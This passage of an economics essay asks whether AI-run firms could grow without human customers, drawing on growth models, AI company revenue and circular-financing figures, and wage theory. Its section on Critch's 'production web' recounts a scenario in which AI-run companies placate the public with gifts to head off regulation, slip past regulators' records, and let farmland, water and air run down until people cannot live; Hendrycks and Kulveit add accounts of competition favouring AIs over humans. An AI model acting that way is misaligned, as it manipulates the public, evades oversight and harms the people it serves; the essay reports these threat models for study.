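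Growth can also depend on whether a product is used to make more of itself. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) compares two versions of a growth model. In one, AI replaces workers in making final goods but isn't used to produce AI, and growth levels off once AI has replaced all the workers it can. In the other, the AI sector also uses its own output in place of labor, so growth continues and the wage gap between different workers keeps widening.

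### Why anyone would build a loop

Alexander himself doubted that such a loop would form. He reasoned that the first companies had to sell to people because there were no other customers. Later companies could sell to earlier ones, but every firm would still serve human demand, directly or through other firms. Nobody wants a loop of steel and mining robots, so nobody would pay to set one up, and it could form only by accident. He made a similar argument about ownership. Human investors funded the first firm, so however many firms own one another, people should be the "stockholders of last resort", though he was less sure of this step.

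The argument about customers explains why firms start, but not whom they serve later. A mill that opened to supply carmakers will sell to a robot maker that pays more. Investors can finance a loop without wanting one, as long as they want a return of 67 percent, and competition would bring in others who want the same. Alexander also allowed that if a hundred layers of firms separate a mine from any household, and each layer serves the next slightly badly, the mine may end up doing something that no household wants.

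His argument about owners is stronger. If people finance the loop for its returns, they own it and can take out up to 40 percent of the robots each round without shrinking it, so the loop would not be pointless for them.

But owners don't have to be human forever. Alexander imagined a philanthropist who sets up a self-running charity for mathematical research. The charity would be a nonhuman buyer that pursues something for its own sake. He thought it would matter little, because its influence would depend on its share of the money, perhaps 0.1 percent. But that share could grow. Suppose people own 999 robots and the charity owns one. People spend half their profit on themselves, so their holding grows by 33 percent a round, while the charity reinvests everything and grows by 67 percent. After 31 rounds the charity would own as much as all the people together. It could then start to spend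 on mathematics, and that spending would be final demand in the full sense, with no human consumer behind it.

A young loop may also depend on people's savings. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when automation could fund its own expansion. Their model includes physical capital, human labor and "artificial labour", meaning AI that does a worker's job but that investors can own and multiply like machines. Workers and owners each save part of their income. Early on, workers' savings fund some of the new automation. But automation may cut workers' pay and so reduce their savings, which can undermine its own funding. "Breakaway" comes when savings from the income of capital and artificial labor can cover all the investment needed to maintain and expand automation.

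Edhan and Hellman find that further automation can make breakaway easier to sustain, even if it lowers total output, as long as it shifts enough income from workers to capital and AI. Investors who look ahead may also start relying less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful to them, because they expect wages to shrink. People who hope that firms will always need their investment therefore have less time than they might infer from current figures.

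This financial independence differs from the technical ability of machines to make more machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the technical side, an industrial base that extracts materials, makes parts, assembles robots, builds factories and power plants, and keeps doubling without being slowed by a shortage of human labor. In the past, firms that accumulated machines eventually ran short of people to work with them. Robots might be able to copy themselves before their owners can pay for the copies, or the owners might have plenty of money but still be short of mechanics.

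### What human money is worth

Customers usually matter to a firm because they bring money, which is useful only for what it can buy. In a closed machine economy, everything the AI-run firms want to buy comes from other AI-run firms.

Suppose the AI-run firms pay 100 in taxes, the government passes the 100 on to households, and the households spend it on the firms' electricity. The firms then have their 100 back and less electricity, just as if they had given the electricity away. The same holds if the firms pay the 100 to households as a dividend instead. The payments determine which people get the electricity, but they bring the firms nothing they didn't already have.

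Kalecki described a case of this kind. If a government taxes profits and spends the money on weapons, arms makers have a buyer for goods that might otherwise go unsold. But total profits do not increase, so the government is in effect taking the goods.

Luxemburg quotes Tugan-Baranovsky's explanation that England needed export markets to pay for its imports. AI-run firms could be in a similar position toward people. They would have reason to sell to people only if they needed to pay for human labor, land or something else that people control. Kalecki added that exports create extra demand only by the amount that they exceed imports, and that outsiders can cover the difference only by borrowing or selling assets. People who bought more from AI-run firms than they sold to them would likewise have to borrow or sell property, and a loan they could never repay in anything the lender wanted would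 be a gift.

This reasoning applies to AI-run firms as a group. A single power company can buy steel with a household's dollar as easily as with a data center's. Each firm would therefore keep serving people who could pay, even if the firms as a group would grow faster without those customers. The firms in the layoff model made the same kind of private calculation, each ignoring most of the sales that its automation destroyed. Here the calculation works in people's favor, because each firm ignores that its sales to households leave fewer robots and less steel for the rest of the machine economy.

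So people with money would still find suppliers, but they would need a way to keep getting money. Their leverage would come from an input if firms pay them for one, from ownership if they live on dividends, and from the law if they live on public benefits. Savings can last for years, but people can spend them only once. A government could also create new money and hand it out, which would change who gets the electricity and perhaps raise its price, but the electricity would still come out of the firms' own production.

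One exception follows from Kalecki's point about investment. If AI-run firms have stopped investing and their machines stand idle, they give up very little by serving people. Human spending would then raise output instead of diverting it.

### A model in which people and AI stop trading

*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models a fixed amount of money circulating among AI agents and people. In each round, every agent spends fixed shares of its money on its own products and on those of others. It keeps the money it spends on its own products, while the rest goes to the sellers for the next round and comes back only if others buy from it. An agent's long-run benefit is the average amount of money it holds per round multiplied by the benefit it gets from each dollar it spends.

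Suppose an agent, B, spends all its money on the products of another agent, A. A gets a benefit of *a* per dollar from its own products and *b* per dollar from B's. If A buys nothing from B, it ends up with all the money and its benefit is *a*. If A spends everything on B's products, each holds half the money on average and A's benefit is *b*/2. Buying from B is worthwhile for A only if *b* is at least twice *a*.

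Cai and colleagues prove a general version of this. An equilibrium here is a set of spending choices that no agent could improve on by changing only its own. Unless both agents can at least double their benefit per dollar by buying from each other, the only equilibrium is for them not to trade. Even if both can double it, buying nothing remains an equilibrium, because an agent that starts spending alone never gets the money back.

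An example with three agents shows why it matters whether the money an agent spends comes back to it. The first agent gets a benefit of 9.8 per dollar from the second agent's products and only 1 from the third's. It still does best by spending everything on the third, because the third spends half its money on the first agent's products and the second spends only 1 percent. The first agent ends up with about 27 percent of all the money if it buys from the third, compared with 3 percent if it buys from the second. However, its long-run benefit is only slightly higher when it buys from the third, at about 0.274 compared with 0.271.

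The theorem that bears most directly on AI-run suppliers involves two powerful AI agents and two less capable humans. Every buyer gets more per dollar from either AI agent than from either human. Cai and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium the two groups buy nothing from each other. An AI agent that bought from a human could do better by spending the same money on itself, since it would get more per dollar and keep the money too. In this model, humans stop buying from the AI agents because they couldn't earn the money back and would end up with nothing, not because the AI agents refuse to sell to them.

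In that case the AI agents would not need human customers, but people would no longer depend on AI-run suppliers either and would go on trading among themselves. This is more comforting in the model, where humans can always produce for each other, than it would be in a town that had sold its farmland and power station to AI-run firms.

The proof relies on strong assumptions. Its agents care only about their average benefit in the very long run, whereas a hungry household will spend its last dollar on food today. The benefit per dollar also never changes, so sellers can't attract buyers by lowering their prices. In a real market, people who had lost their customers would charge less. A mechanic who cuts her price to a tenth gives ten times as much work per dollar, and an AI-run firm may then find her cheaper than its own machines. Trade could resume if she can live on a tenth of her old pay.

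## Whether sales to people would shrink to a small share

The steel mill and the robot maker could grow without human customers, but real firms started out selling to people and would need a reason to shift to other customers. The reason usually suggested is competition. Firms that wait for people to make decisions lose business to faster firms that don't, and the faster firms may find it easiest to deal with one another.

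### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, turned this idea into a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It goes roughly like this:

1. Technology companies sell software that studies a business's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can do almost their whole job, including settling quarrels among the staff.
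2. Companies that automate less fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces even some chief executives.
3. The most automated companies negotiate fastest. Those in materials, real estate, construction and utilities build up a small economy of trades among themselves, along with manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything. Together they can operate without any input from other companies. Critch calls this group the "production web".
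4. Software and robots replace the human workers at most of these companies, who leave with generous retirement packages. The companies sell people a wealth of goods at very low prices.
5. Banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they would need to follow the money. Lawsuits fail because antitrust law looks at whether consumers are getting a good deal, and they are.
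6. People eventually realize that the companies' goals don't include human survival. By then the factories are well defended, and people rely on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to appease anyone, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen run down until people cannot live.

Critch wrote several versions of the scenario. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate too and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and the strict ones relax theirs. The fastest version starts with software that brokers deals by email and, in little more than a year, reaches factories that build more factories. All of them end the same way because competitive pressure drives each one, no matter who carries out the steps. Critch concluded that fixing or shutting down one AI system or company might not be enough, and that people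 may have to reduce the competitive pressure.

People in these stories remain customers until late in the story. In the fast version, the AI-run organizations even build free houses and give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage calls for regulation. They do this because people can still stop them, and the danger comes when people no longer can. Critch's story is therefore mostly about people losing the power to shut firms down, and only partly about losing the power to stop buying.

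Critch's argument doesn't fully establish that automated companies would form their own economy. A steel mill may well prefer a buyer that signs in two seconds to one that takes two weeks, but a human-run carmaker can be just as fast if it lets software sign for it. Speed explains why people would stop making the decisions, but not why they would stop supplying the money. Critch also leaves out what the shareholders do with the profits. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, replied that AI systems that faithfully served their owners would leave people in control of the wealth.

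### What competition rewards

Dan Hendrycks argues more generally in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that companies have to rely more on AI to stay competitive, so they will mostly copy the systems that reach their goals with little human help. He compares people's future position to that of gorillas, which are at risk of extinction because their needs conflict with human goals, even though hardly anybody wants to harm them.

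Selection doesn't always work against the people who depend on its results, though. Farmers have bred sheep for thousands of years without making them better at surviving on their own. If people choose which AI systems to copy, they can choose the ones that serve them, provided they can tell which ones do.

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) studied a model market in which each firm runs one machine that uses electricity and wears out after one round. The machine's software determines how much of the output becomes new machines, and the rest becomes consumer goods. People own all the firms and electricity. They do best if each machine makes exactly one replacement and otherwise produces consumer goods.

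Now suppose a copying error produces a machine that makes 1.01 replacements, each with the same flaw. If nothing holds them back, the flawed machines double relative to the others about every 70 rounds. If buyers could read the software perfectly, they would pay less for flawed machines, firms would run those machines less, and the flaw would die out. But if buyers see only imperfect signs of how a machine performs, a small flaw barely lowers the machine's price. Ely and Szentes prove that as a flaw gets smaller, the market's penalty shrinks much faster than the flaw's advantage in spreading.

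For example, suppose the advantage equals the size of the flaw and the penalty is ten times the square of that size. A machine with a 20 percent flaw gets an advantage of 0.20 and a penalty of 0.40, so it dies out. A machine with a 1 percent flaw gets an advantage of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.001, so it spreads, and then another small flaw can spread in the same way. In the only stable outcome of Ely and Szentes's model, machines make nothing but machines and people consume nothing, although they still own everything.

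The result relies on each machine passing its own software on to the next, but a real robot maker can load a tested master copy into every robot and correct the software later. The result also describes where the economy settles, but not how long it takes to get there. Owners who received fewer goods every year would have good reason to investigate the decline.

Competition can also reward AI systems for helping people. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model families of AI systems that share software and data centers, so one failure can disable a whole family. A family that spends some of its resources on helping people makes fewer copies of itself in normal times. If people support all AI families equally, the helpful family loses out to the others. But if people repair the helpful systems first after a failure, a family that does some helping grows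 faster in the long run.

Customers do something similar when they pay only the shops that serve them well. But Lo and Zhao find that the incentive disappears if people can't tell well enough which systems helped them, or if the systems become good enough at repairing themselves. It can also disappear if the number of systems grows, because people can do only so much repair work. With ten times as many systems, each gets a tenth of the help. Checking which systems deserve help also takes effort and benefits everybody, so each person is tempted to leave it to others.

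Even when the AI systems keep giving people some help, it may be too little to stop the human population from shrinking. But if the systems can't repair themselves at all, they decline along with the people who repair them. In the model, this dependence stops them from driving humanity to extinction, even if they do little for people.

### Losing influence and losing necessities

Kulveit and colleagues start their argument with the wages that people lose when AI does their work. They expect AI to replace workers partly because firms compete with each other, but they also give other reasons. A company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, whereas a human expert needs years of training. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people, but face few similar costs for AI. And people who expect machines to take over a job stop training for it,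 which makes the takeover more likely.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes, one of which is "relative disempowerment". In it, people stay well off and may get richer through shares or public payments, but their part of the economy keeps shrinking. Most economic activity ends up serving AI operations, such as vast calculations toward goals that mean nothing to people. They consider this an enormous loss even if nobody's living standard falls, because humanity can no longer direct most of its resources.

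In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to get basic necessities in an economy that looks rich. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Firms might stop maintaining supply chains that only people need, because other business pays better. Financial markets might move too fast for people to take part. Some things, such as entertainment in virtual worlds, could still stay cheap.

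A household can slide from the milder outcome into the worse one even while its income rises. Suppose its income grows by 3 percent a year and the price of electricity by 10 percent. After ten years the household has 34 percent more money, but electricity costs 159 percent more, so its whole income would buy only about half as much electricity as before. Prices are less likely to outpace income in this way for electricity than for land, because when AI-run firms pay high prices for power, others have a reason to build power stations, while farmland is harder to add. Food may therefore be a greater worry than electricity, at least if AI-run firms want the same fields for solar panels or factories.

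### When AI systems want things for themselves

Economists usually treat a firm's profit as a means for its owners and workers to consume. In February 2026, Kulveit argued that this assumption fails if AI systems own capital and have goals of their own, and that what they spend on those goals should count as consumption. By that definition, the spending of Alexander's mathematics charity would be consumption.

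This kind of spending can be difficult to tell from investment. An AI-run firm may build a data center to earn more money, or because it wants the answers to certain calculations. One test is whether it would still build the data center if doing so never raised its income. National accountants don't apply such a test and would probably record the data center as business investment either way. A power company can sell electricity to a system that pursues theorems, whether or not the system has any feelings about them.

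If such buyers exist, people can be dispensable even if every chain of sales must end with a consumer. But AI consumption also slows growth. The steel-and-robots loop stops growing when 40 percent of the new robots leave it, even if some leave to do mathematics for AI systems. An AI system that consumes falls behind one that reinvests everything. So while AI-run firms compete to grow, most of their spending is likely to be investment, and large-scale AI consumption may come late.

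### How fast a share can fall

Suppose, for illustration, that AI-run firms at first make 90 percent of their sales to people and 10 percent to one another. Suppose also that sales to people grow by 3 percent a year and sales between the firms double every year.

| Years from now | Sales to people | Sales between AI-run firms | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 1 | 93 | 20 | 82% |
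| 3 | 98 | 80 | 55% |
| 5 | 104 | 320 | 25% |
| 10 | 121 | 10,240 | 1% |

The general formula is

people's share after *t* years = 1 / (1 + (10/90) × (2/1.03)^*t*)

Sales between the firms overtake sales to people during the fourth year. People buy a third more after ten years than at the start, so nobody in the example has become poorer. AI-run firms would lose nine tenths of their sales if people stopped buying in the first year, but about 1 percent if they stopped in the tenth.

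How quickly people's share of sales shrinks depends on how much faster sales between the firms grow than sales to people. If sales between the firms grew by 20 percent a year instead of doubling, people would still account for 66 percent of sales after ten years. Doubling every year for ten years means growing a thousandfold, and anyone who expects that has to explain where the ore, land and electricity would come from.

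Sales to people would also keep their share of the total if people's incomes kept up. If these sales doubled every year as well, they would reach 92,160 after ten years and still make up 90 percent of the total. People could receive this income without being useful to the firms. They could own the firms and spend part of the profits, like the owners of the steel-and-robots loop, or governments could tax the firms and pay people a fixed fraction of the proceeds.

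If people's incomes start to keep pace late, they preserve only the share of sales that people still have by then. Suppose people's spending grew by 3 percent a year for five years and then doubled every year. Their share would stay at 25 percent from then on. After ten years they would be buying 3,339 worth of goods, far more than the 121 they would buy if growth had stayed at 3 percent, but less than 4 percent of what they would have bought if their incomes had kept up from the beginning.

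Wages might keep up if buyers were willing to pay extra for things that people make. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, tested this in three studies with 1,025 participants, some of whom designed computer games with an AI coding agent while others bought them. Games that an AI designed on its own did better than games by amateurs and by professional creatives. Buyers weren't willing to pay more when told that a person had designed a game. People may feel differently about nurses or live concerts, but these results give little support to the idea that a general taste for human work will protect incomes.

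A falling share of sales to people can also make the firms look more independent than they are, because more firms may be sharing the same work, as with Kautsky's shirt. A sale between two AI-run firms makes them less dependent on people only if the product would still sell after households stopped buying. The same caution applies to figures on who pays AI companies today.

### Who pays AI companies in late 2026

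People still run OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, but their customers give some idea of how far the AI business has moved away from selling to households.

By August 2026, OpenAI was earning more from businesses than from consumers, months earlier than it had expected. IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026) reports that its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that month that consumers had brought in about 60 percent of revenue at the start of the year and businesses 40 percent. In July alone, consumer revenue rose by 20 percent and business revenue by 32 percent.

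OpenAI's quarterly revenue passed $10 billion for the first time in the third quarter, and its business sales doubled from the previous quarter, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said businesses accounted for more than half of that quarter's revenue, Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*.

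Figures like these can change a lot. In October, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion, when earlier reports had implied about $70 billion. According to Blake, differences in accounting explain part of the gap.

"Businesses" is a broad category that covers a bank, a bakery and another AI company. Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells shares to the public, gives a little more detail. According to 程 (2026), in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, two unnamed customers each provided 12 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, or about $1.1 billion together. Some investors have guessed that they are Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which sell AI tools to programmers.

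If that guess is right, about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from other sellers of AI. But programmers or their employers pay for those sellers' tools, and most of the employers sell to people, directly or through other businesses. Anthropic would still depend indirectly on sales to people, as a steelmaker does when its steel goes into family cars.

These customers also have bargaining power. Cursor and GitHub Copilot both offer models from Anthropic's rivals, and many of Anthropic's other large customers have no long-term contracts. Anthropic, however, had promised to spend at least $518 billion on computing infrastructure over about ten years, and it cannot cancel 80 percent of that. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that this would badly squeeze the company if demand slowed. In Emerson's terms, the customers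 have other suppliers, while Anthropic needs buyers to pay its bills.

The commitments have since grown to $895 billion in Anthropic's amended filing, according to *Is there an AI bubble?*, Francis's map of deals in the industry. Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter was $17.0 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue, and about half the money falls due before the end of 2030. But revenue is growing very fast. Anthropic took in more than three times as much in that quarter as in all of 2025.

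### Suppliers that fund their own customers

Chipmakers, cloud companies and AI labs also finance one another. In 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which in turn promised to fill new data centers with millions of Nvidia's chips (Smith 2025, *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*). At first sight this looks like the beginning of a closed machine economy.

*AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) summarizes a study of how common such ties are, covering 1,246 AI firms and 972 investments. The study is by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. From 2021 to 2025, 55.2 percent of the investment in AI firms came from other AI firms. When one AI firm invested in another, the two also had a supply relationship in 16.1 percent of cases, but those cases made up 46.4 percent of the money. These circular deals were therefore larger on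 average than the others. But AI firms put only 28.7 percent of their investment into other AI firms.

Nvidia's shareholdings in other companies rose from $35.1 billion in late January 2026 to $93.9 billion in late July, according to Lee. In August, Nvidia also guaranteed up to $105 billion of obligations for an OpenAI data center in Ohio, where it is the only chip supplier. But announced sums can be much larger than signed ones. According to Francis, the guarantee began as a reported $600 billion financing plan.

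Cloud companies do the same. *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia* (Baker, 2026) reports that Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 and another $5 billion in 2026, and that Alphabet, Google's parent company, invested $10 billion in 2026. Anthropic buys computing power from both. This funding doesn't necessarily bring control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners", that generally carries no votes.

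As Baker puts it, "paying customers to buy your stuff is not profitable". For example, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI lab, which spends it all on chips that cost the chipmaker $3 billion to make. The chipmaker gets its $10 billion back and can report a $7 billion profit on the chips, but it has $3 billion less in cash and holds shares in the lab instead. Those shares may turn out to be worth more than that if the lab earns enough from its customers, but if the customers never come, the chipmaker has lost $3 billion despite the profit it reported.

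The steel-and-robots loop differs from a circular deal because each round leaves more robots, which produce the steel for the next. A circular deal leaves more chips in a data center, and those chips help pay for the next round only if somebody pays to use them or if the AI running on them makes chips cheaper to produce. Around 2000, telephone companies that had borrowed from equipment makers to buy equipment found that the loans had only delayed the need for paying customers.

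*Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) reports that companies are financing a growing share of AI construction with long-term debt and complex arrangements that don't appear on their balance sheets. The BIS warned in June that firms often disclose the terms of circular deals poorly and may pledge the same asset more than once (Quartz, 2026). It also thought a collapse in AI investment could disrupt credit markets about as badly as the 2008 financial crisis did (The Next Web, *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets*, 2026). Lenders would hardly face losses on that scale if AI companies could already pay for their own growth.

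### Whose money an AI agent spends

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, can also buy things. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) discusses agents that shop for a person as a "proxy consumer". Nobody can specify everything they want in advance, so the agent will sometimes buy the wrong thing.

If a million household assistants make unrelated mistakes, some order too much soap and others too little, but the errors largely cancel out and the soap maker still sees roughly the right demand. If the assistants all lean toward one marketplace, or if a seller learns to manipulate them, prices stop reflecting what people want. People can then lose influence over what firms produce even if they spend as much as before.

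Hadfield and Koh contrast this with AI that helps produce more AI, as in Ely and Szentes's model. An AI-run firm's purchasing agent might rent computing power to train its successor. Such purchases could continue even if every household were broke.

A count of payments by AI agents would mix the two kinds of purchase and could mislead about their size. An agent that buys a thousand database lookups at a tenth of a cent each makes a thousand payments and spends one dollar, while an agent that orders a refrigerator makes one payment and spends a thousand dollars. Developers who test a payment system by having agents pay one another also add to the count, though nobody has bought anything. Adding up the money instead of the payments would reduce the distortion from small purchases. To find out whether AI-run firms were replacing human customers, a statistician would also have to know where the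 money came from and who could cut it off.

### When investors lose confidence

AI shares dropped sharply in the fall of 2026, and private valuations came under pressure too. By November 10, according to Francis, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, less than it had sought. Investors were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion for Anthropic, down from talk of $2 trillion a month earlier. Both figures were still higher than the companies' previous valuations, so investors had become more demanding but hadn't given up on AI.

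A closed machine economy would not need to sell to people, but today's AI companies care a great deal about sales because their revenue doesn't yet cover their costs. OpenAI had an operating loss of about $10.9 billion in the third quarter on revenue of just over $10 billion, according to GameBusiness.jp, so its customers paid for about half of what it spent. OpenAI is therefore a long way from what Edhan and Hellman call breakaway, the point at which automation can pay for its own expansion.

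Investors in turn are counting on future customers. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) wrote in January, in *Financing the AI boom*, that the boom could last only if AI firms met high expectations for their earnings. Francis reports that the consulting firm Bain estimates AI would have to bring in $6 trillion a year by 2031 to sustain the current construction. Bain estimates that today's uses could bring in at most $1.8 trillion, so the other $4.2 trillion would have to come from products that barely exist yet.

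Suppliers can also withdraw their support. After Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, left the company in November, Baker predicted that demand for its chips would drop sharply if Huang's successor was less willing to finance its customers. If Baker is right, some of the demand that seemed to come from within the industry depended on one company's willingness to pay for it.

The fall in prices is good evidence that AI companies still need paying customers, but it doesn't show that the customers have to be human. A shareholder would be just as happy with $4.2 trillion from AI-run firms as from households. For now, the buyers who can pay are people and the firms and governments they run. If that changes, investors will notice before most others.

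## What AI-run suppliers need from human labor and land

The steel mill and the robot maker in Alexander's loop don't need human customers, but they do need iron ore. This is the economist Robert Murphy's main reply to Alexander in *No, Robot Overlords Will Not Take Over* (2016), an article for the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE). Alexander's story works only if the ore has no owner or already belongs to the two firms. If people own the ore, Murphy wrote, robots can't make trillions of copies of themselves without human approval, because the firms have to offer the owners something in exchange for it.

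Murphy also objected that steel and robots couldn't keep turning into each other without some outside input, and that the two firms in the loop would earn no return. The objection about returns is wrong if building a robot uses up less than one robot, as when ten robots became 16.7. The objection about inputs helps his case, because the extra robots have to come from ore and energy outside the loop, which somebody owns. If the ore's owners acted together, they could demand up to 6.7 robots a round before the loop stopped growing.

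People would then be customers because they supplied inputs such as ore. The firms would sell them electricity or household robots to pay for those inputs, much as England, in Tugan-Baranovsky's account, exported goods to pay for its imports.

### When the owners sell

In *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords*, Murphy (2016) responded to a reader of his blog who asked why efficient robots couldn't buy all the land and ore they needed, leaving people on the margins without anybody breaking a law. Murphy answered with a comparison he admitted was uncomfortable. He wrote that nobody in 1855 would have expected enslaved black Americans to form a vast separate economy by accident while every property title stayed the same. An owner might free a slave or a robot, but that would be the owner's choice.

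The comparison with slavery weakens his argument, because slavery in the United States ended mainly through a war and a constitutional amendment, against the wishes of most slaveholders. Whether AI-run suppliers need human customers also doesn't depend on anyone freeing a robot. A mining company that people legally own can buy more ore even if software makes all its decisions.

By Murphy's argument, then, people are protected only as long as they keep what they own. Someone who leases out a mine can refuse to renew the lease, while someone who sells it gets more money now but has nothing left to withhold. Each owner has good reason to accept a high price, since one sale barely changes people's collective bargaining power. The firms in the layoff model reasoned the same way about their customers' wages.

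### Wages when machines can do any job

Human labor can lose its value, even though people can't sell it permanently as they can sell a mine. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work. The model assumes that computing power grows without limit and that computers can control machines to do physical jobs.

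Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, and if it doesn't, its price rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, growing food and maintaining infrastructure. Supplementary work, which may include crafts, hospitality and literature, can stay at a fixed amount while everything else grows.

He proves that computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If only people could repair power lines, for example, the amount of repair work would stay fixed while the rest of the economy expanded, and growth would stall. Once computers can do the repairs too, a worker is worth whatever computing power the worker saves:

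wage = computing power needed to do the worker's job × value of what a unit of computing power produces

Suppose that 100 people do work that would take 10 units of computing power each, and that a unit produces $5,000 worth of goods a year. Everybody earns 10 × $5,000 = $50,000. Now let the amount of computing power grow:

| Units of computing power | Total output | Wage | Labor's share of income |
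|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 million | $50,000 | 50% |
| 9,000 | $50 million | $50,000 | 10% |
| 99,000 | $500 million | $50,000 | 1% |

In Restrepo's AGI economy, nobody's pay falls, but labor's share of income tends to zero because almost all the growth goes to the owners of computers. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that in the AGI economy "we would not be missed".

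The workers have even less bargaining power than their share of income suggests. If all 100 walk out, output drops by $5 million in every row, which is half of total output in the first row. But the firms also stop paying $5 million in wages, so losing the workers leaves them no worse off, even though people can earn a good living from these jobs.

The cost of the computing power needed to replace people also limits their pay in supplementary work. Some of this work may be left entirely to people, but only because so many of them are available that they cost less than that computing power.

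The timing of any of this is hard to predict. Comparing the computing power of machines and brains is a poor guide to it, because software, like a pocket calculator, can replace a worker without imitating a brain. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 calculations a second and that all the world's computers can perform 10^21, the equivalent of only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. By that measure, humans still do nearly all the world's thinking. The comparison is more informative about the distant future. If computing power reached 10^54 calculations a second, the long-run figure he cites, the brains of everyone now alive would add less than one part in 10^26.

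Workers' bargaining power during the transition to automation depends on whether chips or software arrive first. If the software can already do a job but chips are scarce, firms automate gradually and wages change smoothly. If chips are plentiful and only the software is missing, people who can do the job earn a large premium until the software arrives, when their pay drops at once.

### Comparative advantage when the rival can be copied

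Economists often answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo developed to explain why a country gains from trade even with a partner that is better at making everything. The same reasoning applies to a firm that can use either an AI system or a mechanic. Suppose that their abilities are as follows and that each design is worth $1:

| | Repairs per hour | Designs per hour | Designs given up for each repair |
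|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Mechanic | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The AI system is better at both jobs, but every repair it makes costs the firm $10 in lost designs. The firm should therefore keep it on designs and pay the mechanic up to $10 a repair. She gains if she earns more than the $2 an hour she could make from designs.

This assumes that the firm's AI time is limited, but Kulveit objects that the firm can start another copy of the AI. If a copy costs $1 an hour to run and makes ten repairs in that hour, the mechanic can't charge more than 10 cents for a repair. Competition also pushes the price of a design down to a cent, so she would now earn only 2 cents an hour from designing. She still has a comparative advantage in repairs, but it earns her at most 10 cents an hour, which won't keep her alive if she needs $3 an hour to eat.

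Kulveit adds that humans may be unable to earn even such tiny wages. A human worker is slow compared with a machine and needs explanations, so dealing with her could easily cost more than 10 cents. He compares her to a five-year-old, whom hardly any employer today would hire at any wage.

Restrepo is more hopeful, although he too thinks that the cost of computing limits pay. An extra copy always has a cost, because the chips that run it could be doing something else. He also proves that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. He argues that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. If AI-run firms offered the mechanic 10 cents, she could repair machines for other people at the old wage.

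But she would need machines to repair and customers with something to pay her. The people in the zone would need farmland, metal and fuel, and would have to bid against AI-run firms for them. Restrepo grants that his proof fails if such resources are scarce. He expects the damage to be limited because AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, wages and rents together would rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor".

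That is true of people as a group, but many people own no land and have only their own labor to sell. A tenant farmer whose rent triples because an AI-run firm wants the field is worse off, whatever happens to total wages and rents. So the least that people can earn by working depends on whether they can still get land and materials to work with.

### Paying for a person

Some workers may be safe from this competition because customers want a person to do the job. In *What will be scarce?* (April 2026), the economist Alex Imas argued that this kind of work will grow as machines make everything else cheap. His first example is Starbucks. The technology to replace baristas has existed for years, and the company tried to automate more and employ fewer people. It then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store.

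Imas argues more broadly that people shift their spending as their incomes rise. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and less than 2 percent do now. Machines made food cheap, and because people could eat only so much, they spent the savings on other things. If AI makes manufactured goods and software just as cheap, Imas expects people to spend more on teachers, nurses, therapists, performers and handmade things. Education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans.

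He also expects rich customers to want what others can't have. In an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. A human artist's work gained 44 percent in value when only one copy existed instead of many, and AI-generated work gained 21 percent. The gain was apparently smaller for AI-generated work because buyers felt it could always be made again.

Philip Trammell, another economist, disagreed in a comment on the essay. He wrote that the rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, and that people today are hundreds of times richer than people were then. Yet people today spend almost none of their income on performers, presumably because inventors kept giving them new things to buy. His objection is a serious problem for predictions about the far future, but less so for predictions about the next few decades. Imas claims only that human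 work will remain a substantial part of the economy, even if labor's share falls.

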